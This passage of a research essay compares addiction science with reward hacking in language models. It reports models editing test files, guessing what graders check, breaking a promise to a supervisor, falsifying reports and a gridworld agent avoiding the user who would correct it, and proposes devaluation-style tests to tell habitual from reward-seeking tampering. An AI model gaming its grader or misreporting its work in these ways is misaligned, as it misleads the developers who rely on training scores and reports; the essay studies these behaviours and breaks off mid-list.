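The hierarchical model that Keramati and Gutkin used to explain blocking provides such a distortion. It is meant to explain why addicted people may rate a drug poorly and still work hard to get it. All its levels can learn by storing values. Brewing tea, for example, is one action at the top level, several at the next (boiling water, putting tea in the pot) and a long series of movements at the bottom. When the last movement completes the plan, the error at level n is, in simplified form,

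δₙ = Qₙ₊₁ + D − Qₙ

where Qₙ is the value at that level, Qₙ₊₁ is the value one level up, and D is the dopamine that the drug adds. The error reaches zero when Qₙ equals Qₙ₊₁ + D. For food, D is 0, so all the levels agree.

*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) simulates a reward of 10 with a D of 2 and adds a punishment of 16 after 150 trials. The table gives the long-run values under the rule, assuming five levels with a bias at each.

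| Level | Food | Food with punishment | Drug | Drug with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 | −6 | 12 | −4 |
| Second | 10 | −6 | 14 | −2 |
| Third | 10 | −6 | 16 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | −6 | 18 | 2 |
| Movements | 10 | −6 | 20 | 4 |

Unlike the overvaluation in Redish's model, this conflict between the plan and the movements has a limit. With five levels, the biases add up to 10, so a punishment above 20 would make the drug's value negative even at the lowest level.

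The conflict affects behaviour only if a low level is in control. Keramati and Gutkin adapt the uncertainty rule so that abstract levels control behaviour at first and detailed levels take over with practice. Punishment therefore deters the user if it comes early, before strong low-level values can develop, but may not if it comes later. Overvaluation and the change of control proceed at different speeds, so a user could overvalue the drug at low levels for some time before becoming compulsive.

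Keramati and Gutkin compare the model with dopamine recordings by Willuhn and colleagues from rats that took cocaine over three weeks. A cocaine cue soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which corresponds to the model's upper levels. The cue triggered release in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training, and only if the ventral striatum on the same side was undamaged. This fits a cascade from one region to the other. But the model's lower levels also learn more slowly about food, so the delay is not evidence that cocaine adds a bias at each step. The rats' training was also too short to make them resistant to punishment. A better test would pair cocaine with a strong punishment after long use. If dopamine represents punishment as negative reward, the cue should push dopamine below baseline in the ventral striatum but keep it above baseline in the dorsolateral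 striatum.

The original model does not discount later rewards. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Palod, Baths and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the same discount factor at every level creates a false conflict between levels, in which even food is worth less at lower levels. One step at a higher level covers several steps at the level below, so lower levels need to discount less per step. If each action divides into two at the level below, a factor of 0.9 at the top becomes about 0.95 at the middle level and 0.97 at the bottom. Each level also has to remove the discount from the value it receives before applying its own. With these changes, food had the same value at every level.

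Palod and colleagues then let agents with three levels choose between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 that led to an unavoidable punishment of 10, with D set to 3. They put one level in control at a time. Agents chose the drug more often when a lower level was in control, and steeper discounting increased drug choice at every level. A rough calculation shows why discounting favors the drug. If D is added once per level and the drug's net reward is 5, the bottom level values the drug at 14 and the food at 15 without discounting. A discount factor of 0.8 lowers the food's value to 12 but the drug's only to 13, because it does not shrink D. Palod and colleagues have not compared the model's discounting with data from people, and the method requires each level to know how far away the reward is.

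### Responding for worthless points

The best-known experiment on habit in cocaine users rewarded them with points instead of drugs. *Carrots and Sticks Fail to Change Behavior in Cocaine Addiction* (Ersche, Gillan and colleagues, 2016) compared 72 people with cocaine dependence, all still using the drug, with 53 people with no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse. According to *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the study, participants saw pictures of animals and learned over 96 trials which responses earned points towards a money reward. Each successful response also produced a picture of another animal. The experimenters then told participants that some of these outcome pictures no longer earned points. Participants had to keep responding when the outcome still earned points and hold back when it did not.

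The cocaine users responded for devalued outcomes significantly more often than the controls. The groups responded equally often for outcomes that still earned points, so the users were not simply more eager to respond. They also did worse on a control task designed to measure memory and self-restraint. Adjusting for scores on that task reduced the test statistic for the difference from 18.2 to 8.8, but the difference remained significant.

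In a second task, participants could press a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. After the experimenters disconnected one wrist from the stimulator, the cocaine users pressed the pedal for that wrist no more often than the controls did. But they were worse at avoiding the shocks that could still occur. The cocaine users therefore showed stronger habits only for rewards, and their difficulty avoiding shocks looked more like weak motivation.

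Cocaine dependence accounted for about 13% of the variation in responding for devalued outcomes. Adding traits, stress and learning performance raised the share explained to 31%, and poor accuracy during training was a stronger predictor than dependence. Ersche and colleagues acknowledge that the habits might result from weak goal-directed learning rather than unusually strong habit learning.

### The case for goal-directed choice

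Hogarth (2020) takes this doubt further in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*. People who have not learned which picture leads to which outcome cannot know when to hold back, so they will look habitual even if they are trying to follow the instructions. When questioned, the cocaine users knew less than the controls about which outcomes followed the pictures and the responses. They also knew less about which response went with which picture, the link that a habit is supposed to strengthen. Hogarth suspects they were less engaged in the task.

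Hogarth counts 11 devaluation tests in human drug users, and eight found no evidence of stronger habits. The other three, including the points task, found stronger habits but also poorer knowledge of the task. The count is less one-sided than it looks, because four of the eight negative tests studied only young adult smokers and two tested avoidance. The remaining two tested reward in people seeking treatment, and neither found stronger habits.

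*Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits* (2021) reports a result that Hogarth's explanation does not easily cover. Cocaine users in the study had no trouble learning which actions led to which outcomes, but they failed to adjust when their actions stopped affecting the outcomes. This failure was more pronounced in people who had used cocaine for longer. Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*, also reject poor learning as the explanation.

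The animal evidence for drug habits depends heavily on whether the rat has a choice. In four experiments that Hogarth reviews, rats learned one response for a drug and another for food in separate sessions. Devaluing the food reduced the food response, but devaluing the drug did not reduce the drug response. This is the best evidence that drugs are especially prone to produce habits. LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund (2013) found in *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* that exposure to a drug can also make rats' pursuit of ordinary rewards habitual. But when rats have two levers for different rewards at once, they usually remain goal-directed. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), cocaine-exposed rats with two levers pressed less for the devalued food, just as unexposed rats did.

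Hogarth argues that human drug users are more like the rats with two levers, since they have many other things to do. Drug users also normally get the drug when they seek it, whereas the devaluation test withholds the reward. A rat that ignores devaluation during the test adjusts as soon as pressing produces the devalued reward again, so a drug habit should also weaken if the drug has become less rewarding.

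Hogarth's own explanation is that users expect a lot from the drug, especially when they feel bad. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked their fill chose tobacco less often after the experimenters put them in a good mood. Those who reported feeling worse after a negative mood induction chose it more often. They received no tobacco during the test, so their choices must have changed because they expected it to be worth more or less than before. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* adds that more severely dependent people were no less sensitive to devaluation of the drug itself in all four studies that tested for a difference.

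A stronger version of habit theory says that drug use eventually becomes compulsive, so that even direct experience of a bad outcome no longer weakens it. Hogarth reviews 15 animal studies of drug-taking despite electric shocks. In 11 of them, the animals that persisted also valued the drug more by another measure, so they may have found it worth the shock. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (2023) supports the habit explanation, though both explanations could be true of the same animal.

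*Does compulsion explain addiction?* (2024) argues that a shift towards habit need not produce compulsion, and that the brain areas for habits and goals overlap too much for a strict division. Ersche (2024) replied in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that the paper's comparison of addiction with obsessive-compulsive disorder ignores what the two conditions have in common. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) responded to Ersche in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*.

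### Drinkers in a virtual bar

The usual tests might miss a subtler kind of habit. A learner that uses the *successor representation* stores how often it expects to visit each later state, with distant visits discounted. It multiplies each of these numbers by the state's current reward and adds the results. Suppose someone at the office expects 0.2 visits to a bar worth 10 and 0.8 visits home worth 1. Leaving work has a value of 2.8. If the bar becomes worthless, the value drops to 0.8 at once, so this person passes a devaluation test. But if the train stops going to the bar, they keep expecting 0.2 visits until they make the trip from the office again.

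Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested whether heavy drinkers rely more on such a map in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. They recruited 260 high-risk and 260 low-risk drinkers online. Of these, 228 in the high-risk group and 48 in the low-risk group met the criteria for alcohol use disorder on a questionnaire. Half of each group searched a virtual bar for glasses of a favourite drink, and the other half searched a virtual apartment for cash. Participants first learned the best route from the start. They then began partway along and found that either a reward had changed or the routes connected differently. Finally, they chose a route from the start again.

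Both groups adapted much better to changed rewards than to changed connections, as expected if they were using a stored map. The high-risk drinkers did not rely on the map significantly more than the low-risk drinkers. Both groups adapted less well to changed rewards in the bar than in the apartment. In the best-fitting model, the weight on the stored map was 0.69 in the apartment and 0.63 in the bar, with the rest on model-free values. An alcohol-related setting may therefore make behaviour slightly more habitual in anyone who drinks.

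This interpretation is uncertain. The standard successor representation did not fit the data because participants also adapted to new rewards on routes they had rarely taken, so Musial and colleagues used a variant they had not preregistered. A planner that learns about connections more slowly than about rewards could also explain the results. Musial and colleagues excluded people who had not learned the best route, which reduces the problem of poor task knowledge that Hogarth raised but may have removed some of the people with the greatest difficulties.

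### What any stored policy predicts

Rats clearly form habits, but the evidence that habits drive human addiction is mixed. For an artificial learner, the habit account predicts that a policy trained on an exploit will keep using the exploit after the reward is removed, until new training changes the policy. Most of this prediction can be made without a model of addiction, because removing a reward cannot change a model whose weights are fixed. The same is true of honest behaviour, so a model trained to solve equations will keep solving them when nobody scores the answers.

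Longer training can make an exploit harder to remove, and explaining this doesn't require a model of addiction either. As described earlier, GRPO provides no correction when all eight answers in a group still use an exploit that now scores 0. This happens in 43% of groups if the model uses the exploit in 90% of its answers, in 92% if it uses it in 99%, and in over 99% if it uses it in 99.9%. The result resembles the effect of extensive training on rats, but it comes from a lack of variety in the model's answers, not from cached values or a transfer of control from a planner.

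Suppose an artificial agent has a planner and several lower levels, each of which learns from the value one level up. The hierarchical model makes the distinctive prediction that the lower levels can favour an exploit that the planner rejects, but only if something adds a further bonus at each level. That condition is hard to meet, and ordinary tampering with the score does not meet it. If the agent tampers with its score to get 100, every level learns a value of 100, just as every level learned the same value for food.

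The rat experiments also suggest that sensitivity to devaluation should disappear with training. A policy that responds only to the situation can't show this change, because it is insensitive to devaluation from the start. A language model could show it, since its policy also responds to information in the prompt. Training might give the model a fixed response to certain tasks, or make it *reward-seeking*, so that it chooses whatever it represents as likely to score well. If experimenters correctly tell the model in its prompt that an exploit no longer earns reward, it should keep using the exploit if its response is fixed, but stop without further training if it is reward-seeking. They can therefore run a devaluation test by changing the information about reward in the prompt while keeping the model's weights fixed.

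## Whether trained models repeat an exploit or pursue reward

Suppose two coding models each edit the test file in 30% of their tasks. One has learned to edit the file as a fixed response to a test that keeps failing. The other seeks reward and edits the file because it predicts that the edit will probably score well. Their training records could look the same, but the models should behave differently in new situations.

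The fixed response should appear in tasks that resemble the training tasks, but a task without a test file would not trigger it. A reward-seeking model could use an exploit it had never encountered, such as flattering a human reviewer. It would also work honestly wherever it expected honest work to score best, so it might pass every check it knew about.

The two kinds of model would also differ in how an exploit could be removed. A reward-seeking model that stops using an exploit because it learns that the exploit no longer produces reward should resume if that belief changes, whereas a model with a fixed response would stop only with new training. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, asks whether a change to training targets a model's actions or its motivations, and suggests that rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it as well as the skill. Penalising a reward-seeking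 model for one exploit might teach it only that this exploit scores badly.

### Turner's argument

Many people expected a capable learner to make reward its goal simply because developers had trained it on reward. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, for instance by choosing to receive a reward for eating pizza without eating any. The argument covers policy-gradient training without a model of the environment, a limit that Turner spelled out in 2023. It has roughly four premises:

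1. Reward affects the policy only through the weight update. In the formula given earlier, the score multiplies a gradient. The policy need not receive the score as an input or represent it at all.
2. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. If a model fixed a bug by following an error message, training strengthens following error messages.
3. Training cannot reinforce an action that the agent never takes. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume far more exploration than any real agent does.
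4. By the time an agent can work out that tampering would raise its reward, it already has other goals, and it judges the plan by those.

Turner concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The essay illustrates the third premise with a drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that spread value backwards from every possible state would eventually lead a person to cross the world to take it. Human learning doesn't do this, because most people never try the drug.

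The first premise correctly describes the update, but the second doesn't specify which computations earn the reward. A language model often reasons in text before it acts, and that reasoning may include a guess about what the tests check. If guessing helps the model earn reward, training strengthens it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several developers. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

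The third premise gives little protection when an exploit is easy to reach. Africa and Ting's models, for example, only had to write a higher grade. The fourth premise assumes that goals form before the agent understands reward, but a language model has read about graders and cheating before it receives its first score. It may already be disposed against tampering, but that disposition would have come from imitating text and following instructions, and experiments would have to measure how strong it is.

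Turner's stated scope also excludes systems that plan with predicted reward. The game-playing program MuZero, for instance, learns to predict rewards and outcomes, searches for moves with high predicted returns, and trains its network to imitate the search. Reward estimates directly guide its choices. Policy-gradient training has no such search built in, but a language model trained this way can still plan in text how to get a high score. Turner's argument therefore refutes the inference that an agent must pursue reward because reward trained it, but it does not establish how often training produces reward seeking.

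### Refusing the first dose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on theories of the brain, similarly argues that a person who foresees becoming addicted can refuse the first dose. The drug would change what they want, but they decide whether to take it based on what they want beforehand. They will therefore refuse only if they already have an aim that the drug would damage. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions can produce agents with aims other than ruthlessly pursuing their own ends.

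Everitt and colleagues formalise this refusal with agents that evaluate the future using their current reward function. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 for each diamond, and flipping a switch would replace it with one that gives 100 per step for doing nothing. An ordinary reward maximiser flips the switch to get the larger reward. An agent that uses its current function has no incentive to do so, because that future contains no diamonds.

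Byrnes's example of a person who avoids heroin most resembles an agent that judges plans by its current reward function and also foresees how a new function would change its later actions. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, that agent avoided the user who would have corrected it, for the same reason that the person avoids heroin. Judging plans by the current function also does not prevent input tampering, because input tampering leaves the function unchanged.

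These agents use an explicit reward function when they plan. A model trained by policy gradients has no such function to use, so any refusal has to come from the policy itself. To refuse, the model would have to recognise the exploit before first using it, predict that using it would change its later behaviour, and have an aim that this change would harm. An agent that starts with random weights in a gridworld can't do any of this, and neither could Olds's rat. A pretrained language model can probably recognise many exploits and predict how using them would change its behaviour, but it may miss subtle ones, such as a reward model that gives higher scores to a certain tone.

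Recognition is not enough either, because the model has to refuse almost every time. If it tampers in one answer in 1,000 and each prompt gets eight answers, about one group in 125 will contain a tampering answer. If that answer outscores seven honest answers that all have the same score, it gets the advantage of 2.65 calculated earlier. A person who refuses heroin 99.9% of the time may never take it, because offers are rare, but a training run can present the exploit hundreds of thousands of times.

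### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

In the devaluation test proposed earlier, experimenters change the information about reward in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this information as part of a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and submits code in the user's preferred style. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs by training the models on synthetic documents, such as articles, memos and textbooks.

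They define reward seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. This is narrower than Turner's definition, under which an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward. Their main experiments used three Python style choices with no right answer: a list comprehension or a loop, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail.

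Changing only the model's belief about the grader gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which European law favoured list expressions. It adopted these expressions because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model that serves users might likewise copy a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

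The solution was to give the grader and the users opposite preferences. One copy of the model trained on documents describing a grader that prefers list expressions and users who prefer loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used list expressions shows whether the grader or the users had more influence. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so the model could not simply imitate an example. Each preference required about 4,600 documents, and each copy trained on both sets, about 20 million tokens in all.

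Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership respectively. In most comparisons, the method correctly identified which authority the model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

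They then applied the method to four checkpoints, saved from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The four authorities (the fourth was invented European law) form six pairs, and each pair required three style choices in two directions, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whichever authority opposed it. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving breaking a promise, but mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

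Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
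| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one in log-odds, which account for starting rates near 0 or 100%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded completion did not create the dishonesty, although the opposite belief nearly removed it. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

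The result most relevant to tampering comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward. Both had learned to modify the test files. On short Python tasks that could be written with list expressions or loops, the gap in favour of the grader's choice, averaged over the three rival authorities, was 86 percentage points for the tampering version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on that exploit had made the models more responsive to an unrelated preference of the grader, which a collection of fixed responses would not explain.

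Training on documents may change more than the intended belief, and models do not always recall the documents while working. Later checkpoints might also absorb or remember the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and judged that none accounted for the rise. The o3 evidence comes from one run, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect during a training course, using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find it. This null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions of their documents and training recipe to get reliable measurements, but it counts against assuming that every such run produces reward seeking.

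### How close this comes to a devaluation test

Like the rat studies, the o3 experiment changes what the learner knows about the consequences of an action and then measures the action without rewarding it. But in the rat studies the food loses its value while pressing still leads to it, whereas the documents in the o3 experiment change which action leads to reward and leave the reward's value the same. A closer counterpart would be a rat learning that the food now comes from the chain instead of the lever. There is no obvious way to make reward itself worthless to a model.

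The rat experiments also tested the response that training had reinforced, whereas most of the o3 experiments measured a neutral coding style. A model could follow the grader's preference on quotation marks and still edit test files out of habit. If a model ignored the documents, the result would be just as ambiguous, because the model might have put users' wishes first or might not have recalled what it read.

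With those reservations, training had opposite effects on rats and o3. Long training made rats with one lever less sensitive to the value of the food, while further reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. If the pattern in o3 also holds for exploits, the habit account's prediction is wrong for models like o3, and more training would make their tampering more flexible.

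### Why training might favour reward seeking

A model with enough fixed exploits could score as well as a reward-seeking one, so the rise in o3 needs an explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for such questions. It treats a model's dispositions as traits whose rates change during training, and divides each change into measurable training pressures. This is meant to show which pressure makes an unwanted trait more common, so that developers can change that pressure. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking.

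The Price equation from evolutionary biology similarly splits the change in a trait's average into selection, which depends on how the trait varies with success, and transmission, which covers changes within the carriers. Suppose that 20% of answers include reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If answers leave copies in proportion to their success, the share with such reasoning rises to 0.12/0.44, or 27%. The reasoning could spread this way without causing the success, for example if the same answers also happened to be more careful.

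*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to a model's internal features during GRPO training on school mathematics problems. To isolate selection, the experimenters trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, though the size and course of the change differed between features.

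The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more practical forecast, made before reinforcement learning begins. It combines how common a behaviour already is with how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers. An equation of this kind, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. It also predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. But if a fixed exploit and reward-seeking reasoning lead to the same edit, they earn the same reward, so success on that task cannot be used to tell which one produced the edit.

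Training in varied environments can favor reward seeking over local exploits. Suppose that a local exploit starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking reasoning, that both succeed equally, and that a full training run adds 10 to the natural logarithm of a successful strategy's frequency relative to honest work. In a single environment, both gain 10, so the exploit stays 1,000 times as common. If the same amount of training is split evenly across ten environments with different exploits, each exploit gains only 1. Reward seeking works in all ten, so it still gains 10 and ends up about eight times as common as any one exploit.

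This invented example assumes that reward seeking learned in one environment transfers fully to the others. If only half of each gain transfers, reward seeking gains 5.5 in each environment and remains about a tenth as common as the local exploit. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, describes a related trade-off in which the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at first, the more diverse training has to be for it to dominate.

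Reading instructions carefully, checking one's work and doing arithmetic all carry over between tasks, as reward seeking does. Varied training tasks therefore give reward seeking and honest general methods the same advantage over narrow exploits. Reward seeking has an advantage over the honest methods only where the grader rewards something other than good work. This makes the prediction less alarming for developers with accurate graders, but training with such graders cannot penalise a reward-seeking model that behaves well.

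### A test on a model that already tampers

A more direct test would start with a model that has learned during training to edit test files. Experimenters would make several copies and make a randomly chosen change to each copy's scoring system. They would then train each copy on documents that accurately describe its own system, which avoids planting implausible falsehoods. After checking that each copy could answer questions about the change, they would give it new coding tasks with its weights fixed and no reward.

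The test should allow for aims other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible as reward seeking. For example, a model might aim to make the tests pass whether or not passing earns a score. The table gives the behaviour each account predicts.

| What the copy learns about its scoring system | Fixed response | Aims for passing tests | Reward-seeking |
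|---|---|---|---|
| Edits make the tests pass and raise the score | edits tests | edits tests | edits tests |
| Edits make the tests pass but no longer raise the score | edits tests | edits tests | stops |
| Edits raise the score, but the tests still show as failed | edits tests | stops | edits tests |
| Edits make the tests pass, but only another file can raise the score | edits tests | edits tests | alters the other file |

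A copy might also stop making the edits because it took the description of a repair as a reprimand. To check this, another group of copies would learn that the developers disapprove of the edits but that the edits still raise the score. A copy that seeks reward should continue, while one that tries to please its developers should stop.

Real models will probably show a mixture. If editing falls from 30% of tasks to 12% after the repair, the edits that disappeared depended on what the model believed. The remaining 12% could come from habit or from tasks in which the model did not recall the documents. Experimenters could estimate how often the model fails to recall them by asking separate copies how the scoring works partway through the same tasks. Running the whole test on checkpoints from early and late in training would show whether the edits become less sensitive to their consequences,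 as the rats' lever presses did, or more sensitive, as o3's coding style did.

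## Scarce alternatives and the discovery of an exploit

Before a model can repeat an exploit out of habit or choose it to get reward, it has to find the exploit and get more reward from it than from solving problems honestly. An exploit that guarantees a pass increases reward much more for a model that solves a tenth of its problems honestly than for one that solves nearly all of them.

Training pushes a learner towards an exploit when attempting it earns more recorded reward on average than the best honest strategy the learner has tried. Suppose an exploit earns 0.6 on average, guessing at a fix earns 0.2 and tracing the bug earns 0.9. A model whose only honest strategy so far has been guessing will turn to the exploit. If it could trace the bug but has never tried, this is a learning failure. If it can't trace the bug, honest reward is scarce and the tampering is reward-optimal, because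 the exploit earns more than anything else the model can do.

### Rats with something else to choose

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats eight choices a day between two levers. One lever delivered an injection of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats were not hungry or thirsty, but 94% of them preferred the saccharin. The preference appeared on the second day.

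The preference for saccharin was hard to change. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold made no difference, and delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds reduced the preference only slightly. Lenoir and colleagues gave 11 rats cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 mg. These rats were addicted by the usual laboratory standard, yet none preferred cocaine after ten days of choosing. Another 24 rats first learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever gave nothing. Once the other lever delivered saccharin, only two still preferred cocaine.

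Lenoir and colleagues present this as a problem for theories in which cocaine's effect on dopamine keeps raising the drug's value, because cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet water does. It is only a partial problem for Redish's model, in which a large enough alternative reward can outweigh the drug at any stage. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* points out that the belief in cocaine's exceptional value rests largely on reports from current and former users and on experiments in which animals had nothing else to choose.

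Social contact can also serve as an alternative to a drug. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and co-workers let rats press one lever for a drug or another to open a door to a second rat. The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). Delaying the social reward or punishing the rats for choosing it weakened this preference, as the comparison of E with H predicts. The choice also seemed to affect later craving. Rats that had lost access to the drug pressed for it much more after 15 days than after one (rising from about 25 presses to 38 in females, and from 15 to 35 in males), while rats that had given it up for company stayed at about 20.

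Animals do not always prefer the alternative to the drug. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that rats almost always took the alcohol, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that most monkeys in earlier studies preferred high doses of cocaine to food, even while losing a lot of weight. Olds's hungry rat stopped at the electric current and left the mash uneaten.

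In the saccharin experiment, the experimenters offered each lever on its own twice every day before the choices began, so the rats knew what each one delivered. Ordinary training of a language model has no such step, and nothing guarantees that the model will try the honest strategy that would have earned the most reward.

### Paying people to abstain

*Contingency management* is meant to give human drug users a better alternative to the drug. They receive money, vouchers or prizes when a test shows that they have not used it. The treatment works well while the payments last. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* found a benefit in 18 of 22 studies that targeted stimulant use. The average effect was 0.70 standard deviations, which means that about three quarters of the treated patients did better than the average untreated one.

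The effect is weaker after the payments stop. *Prize-based contingency management for the treatment of substance abusers* (2014) found an effect size of 0.46 at the end of treatment, 0.33 up to three months later and no detectable effect at six months. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 trials with up to a year of follow-up and did find a lasting benefit, with an odds ratio of 1.22. If 30% of the comparison group were abstinent, about 34% of the paid group would be. Longer treatment gave better long-term results.

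The evidence for smokers is stronger. *Incentives for smoking cessation*, a review by the Cochrane network, concludes with high certainty that incentives raise quit rates even after they end. Pulse, a news site for doctors, reports quit rates of 10.5% with incentives and 7% without.

Most of these results fit a theory in which people choose by comparing the rewards available now. When the payments end, the comparison returns to what it was before, and many patients relapse. The theory less easily explains another result that Pulse reports, that larger payments did little better than smaller ones. It also needs an addition to explain the lasting benefit. Perhaps some people find other rewards while they are abstinent and keep them afterwards, but these trials did not test that.

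### Simulated addiction without a drug

In *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019) built a learner that gets stuck because it cannot identify the better options it is missing. The model does not distort the prediction error, and the rewards and punishments are all available to discover.

The agent starts in the middle of a short corridor. One end has a "healthy" reward of 1, after which the agent returns to the start. The other end has an "addictive" reward of 10, which leads into 14 further states full of punishments. Most of the punishments are 1.2, and the one at the exit is 4. Actions in these states have unpredictable results, so the agent struggles to get out. A visit with ten steps at 1.2 followed by the exit would bring a total punishment of 16, more than the 10 the agent gained.

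The agent combines a model-free learner with a planner:

Q = β · Q(planner) + (1 − β) · Q(model-free)

where Q is the estimated value of an action and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on planning. The planner learns a map of the environment from experience but can recalculate only 50 values at each step. Working out the best policy from a complete map would take about 5,000. The agent also acts at random 10% of the time.

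The model-free part quickly learns to seek the large reward but is slow to learn from the punishments that follow. With a learning rate of 0.05 and all values starting at 0, one visit to the addictive reward raises the value of entering it by 0.5, while one visit to the healthy reward raises its value by only 0.05. A step among the punishments lowers a value by 0.06, and that loss must pass back through a long chain of unpredictable states before it lowers the value of entering the addictive reward.

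Ognibene and colleagues ran 900 agents at each of six settings of β. Each agent spent 50 steps with only the healthy reward available, then 1,000 steps with both rewards. Agents settled either on the healthy reward within 300 steps or on the addictive one within 100, even though agents with the same β started out identical. A few early, partly random choices determined which part of the environment an agent explored. Agents that mixed planning with model-free learning became addicted less often than those that used only one.

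Most of the addicted agents that were purely model-free had switched to the healthy reward by 200,000 steps, which confirms that their earlier behaviour was a learning failure, judged by the rewards they were learning from.

More experience did not always help the planners. With 50 updates per step, about half the agents were addicted after 1,000 steps and up to 90% after 10,000. With 500 updates, the share fell from up to 20% to none. An agent that keeps returning to the addictive reward learns little about the rest of its world, and with few updates per step it cannot plan well enough to make up for that.

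Ognibene and colleagues ran two further simulations. In one, agents that spent longer with only the healthy reward, up to 1,000 steps, were much less likely to become addicted afterwards, even though random actions still took them to the addictive reward now and then. In the other, the healthy reward moved to a new place after 2,500 steps, and a significant share of the agents that had been choosing it then turned to the addictive one.

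Ognibene and colleagues designed the punishments to be hard to map and did not fit the model to data from people or animals, so the simulations show only that this route to fixation is possible. Most training of language models also lacks part of this route, because when a model tampers with its tests, the recorded reward usually includes no later punishment for it to overlook. The split between identical learners, caused by what each happens to try first, could still carry over to language models.

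### Failed exploits, honest work and a rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, watched two small language models discover an exploit. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with about 4 and 3 billion parameters, to solve medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the test code, though no prompt suggested it. Wu and Tang allowed this access so that they could see every attempt, and they say developers would deny it in production.

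Both models went through the same phases in all five runs:

1. In roughly the first 10 training steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed, because the models' own programs could not pass the replacement tests either.
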